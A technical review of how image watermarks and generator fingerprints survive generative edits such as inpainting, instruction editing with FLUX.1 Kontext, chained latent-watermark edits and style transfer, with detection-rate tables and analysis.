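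| Watermark | InstructPix2Pix, whole picture | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, masked region | ControlNet inpainting, masked region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| MBRS | 83.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| TrustMark | 77.7% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| StegaStamp | 93.7% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| VINE-Robust | 97.5% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 93.0% |

DWT-DCT is a classical method that uses no neural networks, of a type that the generator company Stability AI has used. No editor left a useful amount of this watermark. MBRS, which its designers trained to withstand real and simulated JPEG compression, did well under InstructPix2Pix but almost vanished under UltraEdit. So a good result with one generative editor is weak evidence that a watermark will survive another. Lu and colleagues note that UltraEdit follows instructions more closely than the other whole-picture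 editors they used, which may be why it does more harm.

VINE-Robust had the best result in most columns of W-Bench, but its makers also designed the benchmark and trained it with one of the editors used in the tests. W-Bench still showed that surviving compression and surviving an AI edit are separate problems. StegaStamp and TrustMark both scored close to 100% on quality changes in Google's test, at the same false-positive rate, but UltraEdit removed each from about half the pictures or more.

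### Inpainting, upscaling and style transfer

#### Inpainting

UltraEdit can edit with or without a mask. The MBRS watermark survived 99.6% of UltraEdit's masked edits and 7.5% of its unmasked ones. The masks covered between 10% and 60% of the picture, so a good part of every picture kept its original pixels and the watermark pattern in them.

A simplified example shows how a mark can survive the loss of a large region. Suppose that each bit of a 100-bit message sat in its own patch of the picture, and that an inpainting tool redrew 40% of the patches. The decoder would read 60 bits correctly. The other 40 would be random, so about half of them would also match, for a total of about 80. A detector that requires 63 matching bits, which gives about 1% false positives, would still find the mark, but the message would contain about 20 errors. Real watermarks can spread each bit over more of the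 picture, which makes them more tolerant of this kind of edit.

In the example, the tool changes nothing outside the mask. But many tools convert the whole picture into a compressed internal form before editing and back afterward, which changes every pixel slightly. This conversion seems to do little harm to watermarks by itself. When Wu and colleagues passed marked pictures through the converter of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, without editing them, the detectors found all three of their watermarks every time.

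An inpainting service may also add its own watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a generator that has a built-in watermark and fills in part of an existing picture. The watermark appears only in the area the generator drew, because the rest is copied from the original, but the decoder still read the bits clearly better than chance. If the photographer had watermarked the street scene and such a service then removed the passer-by, the finished picture would have the service's watermark in the filled-in patch and the photographer's everywhere else.

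#### Generative upscaling

A generative upscaler keeps the broad structure of its input and redraws the fine detail, so the frequency experiment suggests that a mark in the low frequencies should survive better than one in the high frequencies. This is only a prediction, because neither W-Bench nor the tests by Google and by Wu and colleagues included a generative upscaler. The result probably depends on how much new detail the tool adds, since sharpening existing edges resembles a resize, while redrawing faces and shop signs is closer to an instruction edit.

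#### Style transfer and other whole-picture edits

Style transfer redraws the whole image, so no untouched pixels remain to carry the watermark. The watermark survives only if the redrawing preserves it, and the whole-image columns of W-Bench are the best guide to how often that happens.

An instruction to change one small object can do the same damage if the tool works without a mask. Lu and colleagues observed that editing tools guided only by text often alter the background too. The background can lose much of the watermark even if it looks the same to a viewer or passes an agent's visual checks.

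Rearranging a picture may damage its watermark more than restyling it does. When Lu and colleagues turned watermarked pictures into short videos, nearly all the watermark patterns faded, including those in the low frequencies. The best-surviving watermark was detectable in only about 40% of the frames they checked. They attribute this to object and camera movement. Moving a person across the frame or changing the viewpoint of a still picture might have a similar effect.

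Latent watermarks can survive a single generative edit surprisingly well. In tests by Lee and Cho, detectors found seven of eight latent designs in at least 98.6% of pictures after one such edit. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) discusses an editor that starts from newly sampled noise, which removes the marked noise behind the original picture. Two latent marks were still detectable in at least 98% of the edited pictures. The paper suggests that because the editor uses the original picture as a guide, a pattern that shaped the original's objects and textures can carry over with them.

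Tree-Ring, an early design that alters certain frequencies of the starting noise, was the exception in both sets of tests. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* reports detection rates of 25% and 32% after edits by two different tools, but says the mark was already hard to detect before any editing and that the edits made very little difference. The low rates are therefore not evidence that editing did much damage to the mark.

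### A test with FLUX.1 Kontext

Wu and colleagues used VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark, whose marks detectors could read reliably before editing. SleeperMark puts a 48-bit message into pictures while a text-to-image model generates them. Their main editor was FLUX.1 Kontext, a 12-billion-parameter model that follows written instructions. Black Forest Labs released it in 2025.

The pictures showed bedrooms, churches or general scenes. For bedrooms and churches, the instructions were to replace the type of scene, for instance by turning a bedroom into a bamboo room. For general scenes, they were to change the style, weather or lighting, recolour the main object, or add something small such as a butterfly. Each combination of watermark and picture group had 30 test pictures, and Kontext edited each picture with two different instructions.

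After one edit, at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the detectors found the watermarks in 16–24% of bedroom images, 34–42% of church images and 61–75% of general scenes. Bit accuracy fell to between 57% and 69% for the bedrooms and churches. With only 30 images in each group, any single rate could easily be ten points off, so the ranking of the three watermarks is unreliable. The overall drop is far too large to be chance, and it also occurred with VINE, which was designed with AI editing in mind.

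#### The same mark under different editors

Whether the watermark survived depended heavily on the editor. SleeperMark remained detectable in 99.9% of church pictures after edits by DiffusionCLIP, an older tool that needs separate training for each type of change, compared with 33.9% after edits by Kontext.

This may be partly because DiffusionCLIP converts the input picture partway into noise and works back from there, while Kontext starts from fresh noise and uses the input as a reference. Another method that starts from the input, DDIM inversion, also left VINE and SleeperMark detectable in every test picture. InstructPix2Pix, which starts from fresh noise, left both detectable in all the bedroom pictures, but in the church pictures VINE was detectable in only 63% and SleeperMark in 77%.

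This cannot be the whole explanation, because a third tool that starts from the input, Eff-Diff, left SleeperMark detectable in 99.2% of church images but only 43.9% of bedroom images. The survival rate therefore depends on the combination of watermark, editor and request, so an agent that changes tools between jobs also changes the rate.

### Could a better decoder find the mark?

A low detection rate can mean that the edit erased the watermark, or that the watermark is still there in a form the decoder wasn't trained to detect. In the second case, the decoder's owner could solve the problem by training a better one, without help from the company that runs the editor.

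Wu and colleagues tried retraining the VINE and TrustMark decoders on edited pictures. They watermarked the training pictures with random messages, had Kontext edit them, and trained each decoder to recover the messages. For bedrooms, they used up to 1,600 edits for VINE and up to 3,200 for TrustMark. The retrained decoders found the marks in 15–23% of new edited bedroom pictures, within five percentage points of the original decoders, and adding more edits did not help. Smaller trials with churches and general scenes gave the same result.

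The decoders kept improving on the edits they were trained on, but their performance on other edits soon stopped improving and then got worse. They were memorising individual examples without learning a rule that worked on new pictures.

#### The error bound

Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why such an attempt may have to fail. Their bound is

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/B

B is the length of the message in bits, and every possible message is equally likely. I is the mutual information between the message and the edited picture, which is the number of bits of information about the message that the picture still contains. P is the chance that the decoder gets at least one bit of the message wrong.

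For a 100-bit message, the bound works out as follows:

| Information left in the edited picture | Smallest possible chance of an error in the message |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | No limit from the bound |
| 50 bits | 49% |
| 16 bits | 83% |
| 0 bits | 99% |

The bound holds for every decoder, however large or well trained, because its only input is the edited picture. If two messages would have led to the same edited picture, no decoder can determine which one was embedded. Training can therefore improve a decoder only by teaching it to use information that is still in the edited picture.

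The bound doesn't show how much information Kontext removed, and nobody can measure I directly for real pictures. A working decoder gives only a minimum for I, since whatever it reads must have been there. At their best, the retrained decoders did slightly better than guessing on edits outside their training set, by an amount equivalent to roughly 8 to 16 bits of a 100-bit message. If only 16 bits remained, every decoder would get at least 83% of messages wrong. But a better decoder might show that more had survived, and Wu and colleagues warn against putting such a minimum into the formula.

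The argument for erasure therefore depends on the failed retraining, which makes erasure the most likely explanation but does not prove it. All the edits for a given scene type came from the same 50 pictures, with different messages and instructions, and a decoder trained on only 50 pictures can easily memorise them. One trained on many thousands of different pictures might do better.

The bound also applies to the whole message, whereas a detector for VINE needs only 63 of 100 bits to match. A designer could exploit this by using a much shorter message and using the rest of the signal to repeat it. The watermark might then still show that a picture came from a certain company after it could no longer identify one picture among millions.

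### Retraining the editor

SafeMark, a method proposed by Wu and colleagues, retrains the editor to help watermarks survive editing. The retrained editor's output should stay close to what the original editor would have produced from the same picture, instruction and random noise, and an unchanged watermark decoder should be able to read the right message from it. Training penalises wrong bits and traces each penalty back through the decoder to adjust the editor.

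For Kontext, the researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on with 26 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size. The add-on is active only in the last 6 of the 28 steps in which Kontext builds a picture, when the layout is settled and only fine detail remains. An early version was active in all 28 steps. The watermark survived, but the edits followed the instructions less closely, and some bedrooms never became bamboo rooms.

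The table compares detection rates after one edit by the original Kontext and by the retrained version.

| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | General scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 23.9% → 100% | 42.2% → 100% | 65.0% → 100% |
| TrustMark | 16.1% → 100% | 41.7% → 99.4% | 60.6% → 98.9% |
| SleeperMark | 17.8% → 99.4% | 33.9% → 100% | 75.0% → 97.8% |

The retrained editor still kept the mark detectable in 96.7–100% of pictures when given instructions it had not seen in training. Bit accuracy rose to 92–99%, which is enough for near-certain detection but often too low to read a 100-bit message in full without error correction. Most of the marks also survived ordinary processing afterwards. SleeperMark had the weakest result, falling to 84.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50.

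The retrained Kontext preserved whatever mark it received. Wu and colleagues tested this in two ways, because an editor that had learned to write the training message onto every picture would have had equally high detection rates. When they gave Kontext unmarked pictures, the detectors flagged at most 1.1% of the results. When they gave it pictures with random messages, the decoders recovered those messages with 92–99% of bits correct and found no trace of the training message.

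Image quality usually fell only slightly, though the retrained editor softened some fine textures, such as brush strokes in the style of Van Gogh and streaks of rain. A designer can make the editor agree more closely with the original edits, but this may make the watermark harder to detect. For TrustMark on images of churches, tripling the weight on agreement reduced detection from 99.4% to 93.3%, and a tenfold increase reduced it to 36.7%.

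The method also works better in some cases than in others. With InstructPix2Pix, it raised TrustMark's detection rate on images of churches from 10% to only 61%. It doesn't make a watermark stronger than it originally was, so one that is lost after a slight crop remains just as fragile after a careful edit.

#### Who would have to act

SafeMark helps only if the editor's owner chooses to use it. The photographer cannot retrain the upscaling company's model, and neither can the company that made the watermark or an agent that merely sends pictures to an outside service. After training, the editor needs neither the decoder nor any watermark message to run, so almost all the extra work is in training. That work is modest: for TrustMark and SleeperMark, the main training took 1,000 steps of about 12 seconds on a single graphics processor, or a little over three hours.

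Access to the decoder is a harder condition to meet. The training program has to trace errors back through the decoder's inner workings, so a website that answers "detected" or "not detected" would not be enough. Companies have good reason to keep those workings private. Gowal and colleagues write that removing a watermark is particularly easy for someone who has an open copy of the model. A company that wanted rival editors to preserve its watermark would have to trust each of them with the decoder's inner workings.

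Wu and colleagues also trained separately for each watermark and scene type. They did not test one editor that preserved many companies' watermarks at once in every kind of picture, which is what a commercial service would need.

A service that has both the encoder and the decoder can use a simpler method called re-embedding. It reads the message before the edit, makes the edit with its ordinary model, and writes the message into the result. In direct comparisons, re-embedding gave higher bit accuracy than SafeMark and changed the picture less, and Wu and colleagues recommend it where an encoder is available. However, the version they tested copies whatever bits the decoder returns. The decoder returns bits even for an unmarked picture, so unless the service first checks for a mark, it would write a meaningless message into a picture that never had one.

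Either method can preserve a watermark on a picture that has little else in common with the original. It may be fair for a mark that identifies the street scene's photographer to survive the removal of one passer-by, but it is much less clear that the mark should survive if the street is replaced with a harbour. SafeMark treats both edits alike, so the service or the agent would have to decide separately when an old mark should no longer apply.

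## Does a watermark last through several generative edits in a row?

In the running example, three generative models redraw the street scene, each starting from the previous one's output. A watermark that survives the inpainting can still fade in the upscaling or the watercolour step. In the most detailed published test of repeated edits, detectors still found each of five latent watermarks in every picture after five edits, but found a sixth in only 6%. There is hardly any evidence about post-hoc watermarks beyond a single edit.

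### One edit, eight latent watermarks

Lee and Cho generated their test pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 100 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. They marked the pictures with eight latent watermarks and edited them with five research editors, each at four strengths. Every editor made five separate changes to each picture: it swapped an object, swapped the background, changed the style, changed a colour or similar attribute, and changed a pose or shape. This gave 160 combinations of watermark, editor and strength, with about 500 edited pictures for each.

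All eight methods put the watermark in the noise from which the diffusion model generates the picture. Tree-Ring, HSTR and HSQR alter some of the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading and TAG-WM repeat a 256-bit message across the noise, PRC uses an error-correcting code to set the signs of the noise values, and T2SMark stores a key in one part of the noise and a message in the rest. ZoDiac marks an existing picture by estimating the noise that would have produced it, adjusting that noise until it contains a pattern, and generating the picture again. The detector receives only the edited picture.

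The table gives detection rates at each editor's main setting, at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. The ranges cover the five editors.

| Watermark | After one edit | After one edit and a further distortion (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63.2–80.4% | 35.6–47.1% |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100% | 81.8–90.8% |
| PRC | 99.4–100% | 80.0–92.8% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93.4–96.5% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99.1–99.7% |
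| TAG-WM | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| T2SMark | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |

Editing alone set only Tree-Ring apart from the other seven watermarks. Differences among those seven appeared when Lee and Cho distorted the edited pictures, applying each of seven distortions separately. The distortions, most of them harsh, were JPEG compression at quality 25, halved contrast, blurring, noise removal, two kinds of neural compression, and a brightness change by a random factor between 0 and 7, which can turn a picture black or almost white.

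Lee and Cho designed HSTR and HSQR themselves, but three designs by other groups did at least as well as HSQR. The ranking also held when Lee and Cho reset the thresholds using 600 unmarked pictures instead of 100. At the main settings, no watermark's average changed by more than about four percentage points.

How much the strength setting mattered depended on the editor. Prompt-to-Prompt preserves a picture's layout by reusing the model's record of which words shaped which areas. With this editor, Tree-Ring's average over the edited picture and its seven distorted versions stayed between 38% and 40% at all four strengths. FlowEdit, which changes a picture according to the difference between what a model would do with the old description and with the new one, did far more damage at higher strengths. With Stable Diffusion 3 as its model, going from the gentlest to the strongest setting cut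 the same average from 93% to 59% for ZoDiac, from 92% to 65% for PRC and from 97% to 74% for HSTR. Excluding Tree-Ring, the remaining four marks stayed above 96%.

Style transfer was most often the worst of the five kinds of edit for a watermark, in 77 of the 160 combinations. Object swaps came next with 31. But the differences were mostly small, and at the main settings a watermark seldom scored more than five points lower on its worst kind of edit than on average across all five. When Lee and Cho repeated the InfEdit edits with five new sets of random seeds, the background swap was the worst edit for Tree-Ring and ZoDiac. They changed styles by adding a phrase such as "a sketch of" to the description, which may be gentler than some commercial restyling tools.

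### Five edits in a row

For the sequential test, Lee and Cho used only InfEdit, which builds each edited picture in 15 steps. They used it to swap an object, then change the style, swap the background, change an attribute such as colour, and finally change a pose or shape. Each edit after the first started from the previous edit's output.

Detectors found the Tree-Ring watermark in 98% of the pictures before any editing. Over five successive edits, the rate fell to 77%, 40%, 21%, 12% and 6%, or 6 pictures out of 98. ZoDiac's detection rate fell more slowly, to 77% after the fifth edit. Detectors found HSTR in every picture until the fifth edit, after which they missed it in two. PRC, HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark and Gaussian Shading were still detectable in every picture after all five edits.

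Multiplying the survival rates of separate tools gives a fair estimate of how often a manifest survives them all, because each tool either keeps the record or drops it. The same calculation overestimates survival for watermarks. A single edit left Tree-Ring detectable in 77% of pictures, which would imply 27% after five edits (0.77⁵), more than four times the rate that Lee and Cho measured. For ZoDiac, the calculation gives 95%, compared with a measured 77%. An edit can weaken a watermark without pushing it below the detection threshold, and the next edit then starts with a weaker mark.

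With about 100 pictures per watermark, a detector with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%. The thresholds came from unmarked pictures that had not gone through the editor, so the test does not show how often the detector would wrongly find a watermark in an unmarked picture after five edits. Lee and Cho also did not measure how fully InfEdit carried out the chained requests, and in some of their examples much of the old background remained after the background swap.

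### How the loss accumulates

To follow the weakening that detection rates hide, Lee and Cho measured score separation, written d′ ("d-prime"). A detector gives every picture a score, and d′ expresses how far the scores of marked pictures lie from those of unmarked ones:

d′ = (average marked score − average unmarked score) / √(½ × (marked variance + unmarked variance))

If marked and unmarked pictures have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With a 256-bit watermark, unmarked pictures match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. If marked pictures average 208 matches with the same spread, d′ is (208 − 128) / 8 = 10.

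Suppose that every edit keeps 65% of the separation and that both sets of scores follow bell curves with an unchanged spread. A threshold of about 147 matches gives 1% false positives. The last column uses a stricter threshold of about 166, which would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a million.

| Edits | d′ | Average matches | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at one in a million |
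|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 208 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 180 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 162 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 150 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 142 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 137 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The first edit removes the most matches, 28 on average, but doesn't change detection at the usual threshold. The third edit removes only 12, but this brings the average close to the threshold, and a third of the pictures fail detection. With the stricter threshold, a platform would lose about 70% of the watermarks after two edits, compared with four edits at the usual threshold. Perfect detection at a 1% false positive rate may therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

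The constant 65% is an assumption, and the real rates varied. The first edit left six of the watermarks with 56–70% of their original separation, while later edits left 66–95% of what remained. Watermarks with more separation generally kept a larger share of it. If the watermark in the example kept 60% at the first edit and 90% at each later one, d′ would be 3.9 after five edits, and the detection rate would be 95% instead of 12%.

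The measured values for the whole sequence were:

| Watermark | d′ before editing | d′ after one edit | d′ after five edits | Detection after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 4.05 | 2.83 | 0.92 | 6% |
| ZoDiac | 8.03 | 5.31 | 2.44 | 77% |
| PRC | 9.62 | 5.54 | 3.09 | 100% |
| HSTR | 10.69 | 6.48 | 3.92 | 98% |
| HSQR | 20.67 | 11.65 | 7.82 | 100% |
| TAG-WM | 22.60 | 22.37 | 16.60 | 100% |
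| T2SMark | 23.35 | 14.29 | 9.41 | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | 100% |

Four of the five watermarks with perfect detection lost separation throughout the edits. TAG-WM's starting value means little because its detector read nearly every bit correctly before editing, so its score was already near the maximum. Lee and Cho had no suitable set of unmarked scores for Gaussian Shading, so this test can't show whether its separation also shrank.

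The bell-curve formula fits some watermarks better than others. It predicts 8% detection for Tree-Ring after five edits, close to the measured 6%. For PRC it predicts 78%, but the detector found every mark. This could happen if unmarked scores cluster tightly and marked scores vary widely. The threshold would then lie close to the unmarked average, and a d′ of 3.09 could correspond to about 99% detection. d′ is therefore more useful for following one watermark through a series of edits than for comparing two designs.

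The distortions revealed some loss that did not show in undistorted pictures. PRC's detection rate without a distortion stayed at 100% through five edits, but its detection rate after the brightness change fell from 83% before any editing to 52% after five edits. Its average over all seven distortions fell from 94% to 87%, while ZoDiac's fell from 94% to 64%. The four strongest watermarks still scored above 99%.

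Five edits are too few to show when a strong mark would fail. HSQR lost about 8% of its remaining separation at each of the last two edits. If that rate continued, and its scores followed equal bell curves, detection would drop to half after roughly 15 more edits. Few agents would put a delivered picture through that many generative edits. But Lee and Cho tested only one editor, and a harsher one could bring detection down to that level much sooner.

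A designer can start with more separation by embedding the pattern more strongly. Lee and Cho tested Tree-Ring and HSTR at five strengths, and each increase in strength raised the separation after an edit under all three editors they tried. However, stronger marks also made the picture differ more from the one the generator would have produced without a mark. Keeping edits away from particular areas seems less promising. Measuring how much an edit overlapped with the parts of the picture that most affected the detector's score hardly improved Lee and Cho's predictions of whether the mark would fail.

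### Why the post-hoc marks did worse under FLUX.1 Kontext

In tests by Wu and colleagues, a single edit by FLUX.1 Kontext left 16% to 75% of marks detectable. In Lee and Cho's tests, seven of eight watermarks survived one edit in at least 98.6% of pictures. Both groups aimed for a 1% false positive rate, but they used different watermarks, editors and edit requests, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

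Where a watermark sits probably explains part of whether it survives. Lu and colleagues found that AI editors tend to smooth away a pattern added after generation unless it lies in the low frequencies. A pattern in the starting noise influences the picture's shapes and textures, which an editor is likely to preserve. When the mark is added seems to matter less. SleeperMark is added during generation, yet it was detectable in only 18–75% of pictures after Kontext edited them. ZoDiac is added to finished pictures and did about as well as the other noise-based marks after one edit.

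Repetition may also help. Gaussian Shading writes each of its 256 bits into 64 places in the noise. If an edit left each copy with a 60% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, a majority vote over the 64 copies would still recover the bit about 95% of the time.

The editors also work differently. Those in Lee and Cho's benchmark take a description of the original picture and a new description that differs by a few words, and have mechanisms for carrying the original over into the result. Kontext takes an instruction and starts from fresh noise, with the original as a reference. The underlying model is unlikely to be the main cause, because FlowEdit did little damage to the watermarks at its main setting with FLUX.1-dev, a related model from the same company. However, that comparison favours the watermarks because the FLUX.1-dev edits were slight. By one automatic measure,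 they moved the picture only about a fifth as far towards the requested description as FlowEdit's edits with Stable Diffusion 3 did.

Many of the requests to Kontext were also more drastic, such as turning a bedroom into a bamboo room. Detection was higher on general scenes, where the requests were milder, but at least a quarter of the marks still disappeared.

Tests that partly swap the two set-ups suggest that survival depends on both the watermark and the editor. VINE and SleeperMark, which did badly under Kontext, stayed detectable in at least 99.6% of pictures when Wu and colleagues used the older DiffusionCLIP, which works from a noisy version of the input picture instead of fresh noise. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* reported that two latent marks survived in at least 98% of pictures under an editor that does start from fresh noise. No one appears to have published the direct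 test, which would put Gaussian Shading through Kontext and VINE through InfEdit with the same pictures and requests.

The SafeMark experiments provide the nearest evidence on whether a post-hoc watermark survives repeated generative edits. Wu and colleagues edited pictures with a Kontext model retrained to preserve watermarks, then had a diffusion model add a little noise to the results and rebuild them. Detectors then found VINE in 95% of pictures but TrustMark in only 26%. Even when the pictures skipped the Kontext edit, detectors found TrustMark in only 31% after the rebuilding, so using an editor that preserves watermarks does not ensure that they survive the next model.

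### Writing the mark again after each edit

A watermark doesn't have to survive a whole chain of edits if someone renews it after each one. In *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance*, Li, Nian and colleagues (2026) built such a system for publishers that revise and re-release pictures. They released each of 480 COCO photographs four times, with an AI edit between releases. The editors were FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen Image Edit, InstructPix2Pix and SDXL-Turbo, which makes this the closest published experiment to a chain of modern editors.

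Each time the publisher approves an edit, its software rewrites the entire watermark, so each watermark has to survive at most one edit. The system divides a picture into 256 cells. In 160 of them, the watermark carries a two-bit code for the release at which the publisher last approved a change to that cell. The other 96 identify the picture and the release. When the software rewrites the watermark, it puts new codes in the changed cells and repeats the old codes in the rest.

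The software recovered the right release for a median of 93% of cells after three edits and 87% after seven. Accuracy fell because two bits allow only four values, so different releases often share a code in the same cell. Fading was not the cause, since every release had a fresh mark. With four releases, the right one has a unique code by chance in (3/4)³, or 42%, of cells. For the other cells, the software uses neighbouring cells to choose a release, because an edit usually covers a connected area. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous cells from 26% to 88%.

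In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also used existing post-hoc watermarks to embed a message identifying the release, then edited the pictures once without the publisher's approval. With VINE and TrustMark, the message survived in 30–37% of the edited pictures. That rate is poor for tracing a picture's origin, but it is too high for the publisher, because those edits passed as official releases. Their own system accepted about 2% of the edited pictures as official.

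All four editors also changed pixels almost everywhere. In the median picture, every cell differed at least slightly from the original, although only about 150 of the 256 cells had changed enough to count as revised. When a tool of this kind removes the passer-by from the street scene, we can't assume that the pixels carrying a watermark in the background stay untouched.

Renewing the mark suits a publisher better than a chain of unrelated services, because writing it requires the publisher's secret key, which the inpainting, upscaling and style-transfer companies would not have. The agent's operator could hold a key and renew the mark between calls. But the codes come from the operator's own record of which areas changed, so the operator could instead keep that record and write the mark once, at the end. Either way, a reader who trusts the mark is relying on the operator's record and has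 no independent evidence that the original signal survived the edits.

### Mixed chains, commercial editors and agents

No one appears to have published an experiment that tracks a manifest, a watermark and a generator fingerprint together through an agent's chain of edits. There also seem to be no tests of whether one watermark survives cropping, inpainting, generative upscaling and restyling in turn, or of how well watermarks survive repeated edits by commercial services.

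Lee and Cho tested only part of such a chain. Their seven distortions did not include cropping or upscaling, and they applied them only after the edits, not between them. Cropping could be a serious problem for latent marks, because the detector checks for each piece of the pattern at a certain place in a 64-by-64 grid of noise values, and cropping a picture and enlarging it again moves every piece. VINE probably failed for a similar reason when a crop removed a tenth of the picture. An agent that crops first, as in the street-scene example, might lose the mark before any generative model edits the picture.

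The order of steps may matter in other ways. PRC's results show that a series of edits can leave a mark detectable but less able to withstand a brightness change, so an adjustment that the mark would survive early in a job may make it undetectable later. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about synthetic images, makes the related point that the value of a post-hoc mark depends on what remains after the rest of the workflow.

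Outsiders can now test at least one commercial watermark themselves. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google gave its SynthID detector a full release on 7 October 2026. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms. That case involved only ordinary processing, with no generative edits.

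Testing a chain of generative edits is harder because the editors may add their own watermarks. OpenAI has put SynthID in its image outputs since May 2026, so if someone generates a picture with a Google model and edits it with OpenAI's, a "detected" result may come entirely from OpenAI's mark. However, when Google added SynthID to edits made with the Reimagine tool in Google Photos in 2025, it said that some changes may be too small to label and detect. A tester would therefore need to run an unmarked photograph through the same tools with the same requests. If the detector also finds a mark in that photograph, a positive result for the Google picture is no evidence that its first watermark survived.

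## Can the generator still be recognised from traces in the pixels?

A chain of edits can leave a picture with no manifest or readable watermark, but its pixels may still contain traces of the models that generated it, called generator fingerprints. Classifiers can often use these traces to identify the model behind an unedited picture. After a second model redraws the picture, the first model's traces are usually weaker or gone, and the traces that can still be detected tend to match the second model.

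### Where the traces come from

Most image generators build a picture on a small internal grid and enlarge it to full size. In a latent diffusion model, a network called the decoder does the enlarging at the end, as it turns the compressed internal representation into pixels. The enlarging layers apply the same learned filters everywhere, which can leave a faint repeating texture. The fine grain of a generated picture also differs statistically from a camera's sensor noise, and varies from model to model.

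Livne and colleagues removed either the coarse or the fine detail from pictures by 25 generators. Their classifier could still identify the generator without most of the coarse content, but not without the fine detail. They then added fine detail from one generated picture to a real photograph, a flat grey field or another generator's picture. The more strongly they added it, the more often the classifier attributed the result to the generator the detail came from. This worked, though less well, even after they cut the detail into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and shuffled them.

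Lu and colleagues' frequency experiment showed that AI editors tend to replace fine detail, so fingerprints, which lie in that detail, are vulnerable.

Models that share components often share traces. HiDream uses the autoencoder (the paired encoder and decoder) of the FLUX family, and Livne and colleagues found that its pictures grouped with FLUX pictures. But Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* that a shared design does not guarantee shared traces. Playground v2 has the same architecture and autoencoder as SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, but its makers trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of two older Stable Diffusion families. Output size also affects the fingerprint. When SDXL generated pictures at 512 pixels, below its usual size, none of the 24 sets that Chen and colleagues tested still matched SDXL.

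### How a system names the model

The oldest approach comes from camera forensics. An examiner subtracts a smoothed copy from a picture and correlates the remaining noise with the average noise of many pictures from one source. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how researchers used this method to attribute pictures to GANs, an older type of generator. The analogy with cameras is imperfect, since *Boon or Bane* (2026) found that the noise in AI-generated pictures is not mainly a pattern added on top of the content, contrary to what earlier work had assumed.

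A modern classifier learns the differences between generators from labelled examples. A retrieval system keeps a few example pictures from each generator and finds the closest match to a new picture, so adding a generator takes only a handful of pictures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built one such system, LIDA, in *Attribution as Retrieval*.

LIDA uses only the lowest-order bits of a picture. Each colour value is a number from 0 to 255, stored as eight bits, and the three lowest bits contribute very little to what a viewer sees. LIDA sets a value to 0 if all three of these bits are zero and to 255 otherwise, so 200, which is a multiple of eight, becomes 0, while 201 becomes 255. A neural network converts the resulting map into a set of features and compares them with those of the stored examples.

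GenImage contains real photographs and pictures from eight generators. With one stored example per generator, LIDA's closest match was right for 40.4% of pictures, and with ten it was right for 54.0%, compared with 11.1% by chance. With ten examples, it identified 98.5% of pictures from BigGAN but only 23.6% from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the task was only to distinguish between real photographs and pictures from GANs, Midjourney and other diffusion models, it was right 88.7% of the time.

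Livne and colleagues retested LIDA on their own, larger sets of generators. It identified the correct generator for 24.0% of pictures in a set of 25 generators and 17.7% in a set of 27, while their own classifier was right at least 95% of the time on both. Their classifier also outperformed LIDA on GenImage, with about 72% accuracy when given ten labelled pictures per generator. LIDA's low scores are therefore partly due to a weakness in the method rather than a limit on what the pixels contain.

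Some developers deliberately put a fingerprint into a model. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) modify the decoder so that each customer's copy of a model writes its own string of bits into every picture. A matching program read the bits with more than 99.5% accuracy. Although it is called a fingerprint, this behaves like a watermark built into the generator. It can distinguish two otherwise identical copies of the same model, which passive traces cannot do.

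### Ordinary processing

Passive traces can disappear after changes that no viewer would notice. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on pictures of faces from 12 generators. They saved the pictures as JPEGs at quality 95, blurred them slightly, or shrank them to 90% of their size and enlarged them again. The table covers five of the methods. The last three columns give the share of correctly attributed pictures that each method attributed to the wrong generator after the change.

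| What the method measures | Correct before the change | Lost after JPEG | Lost after blur | Lost after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations from real pictures in pixel values | 64% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Noise left after smoothing | 67% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| Strength of each frequency | 81% | 39% | 62% | 94% |
| Statistics of small image blocks | 95% | 45% | 59% | 81% |
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 34% | 37% | 49% |

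The two methods that tolerated these changes were also the least accurate before them. The neural network's losses varied greatly between training runs, so their average is a poor guide to the loss for any particular classifier.

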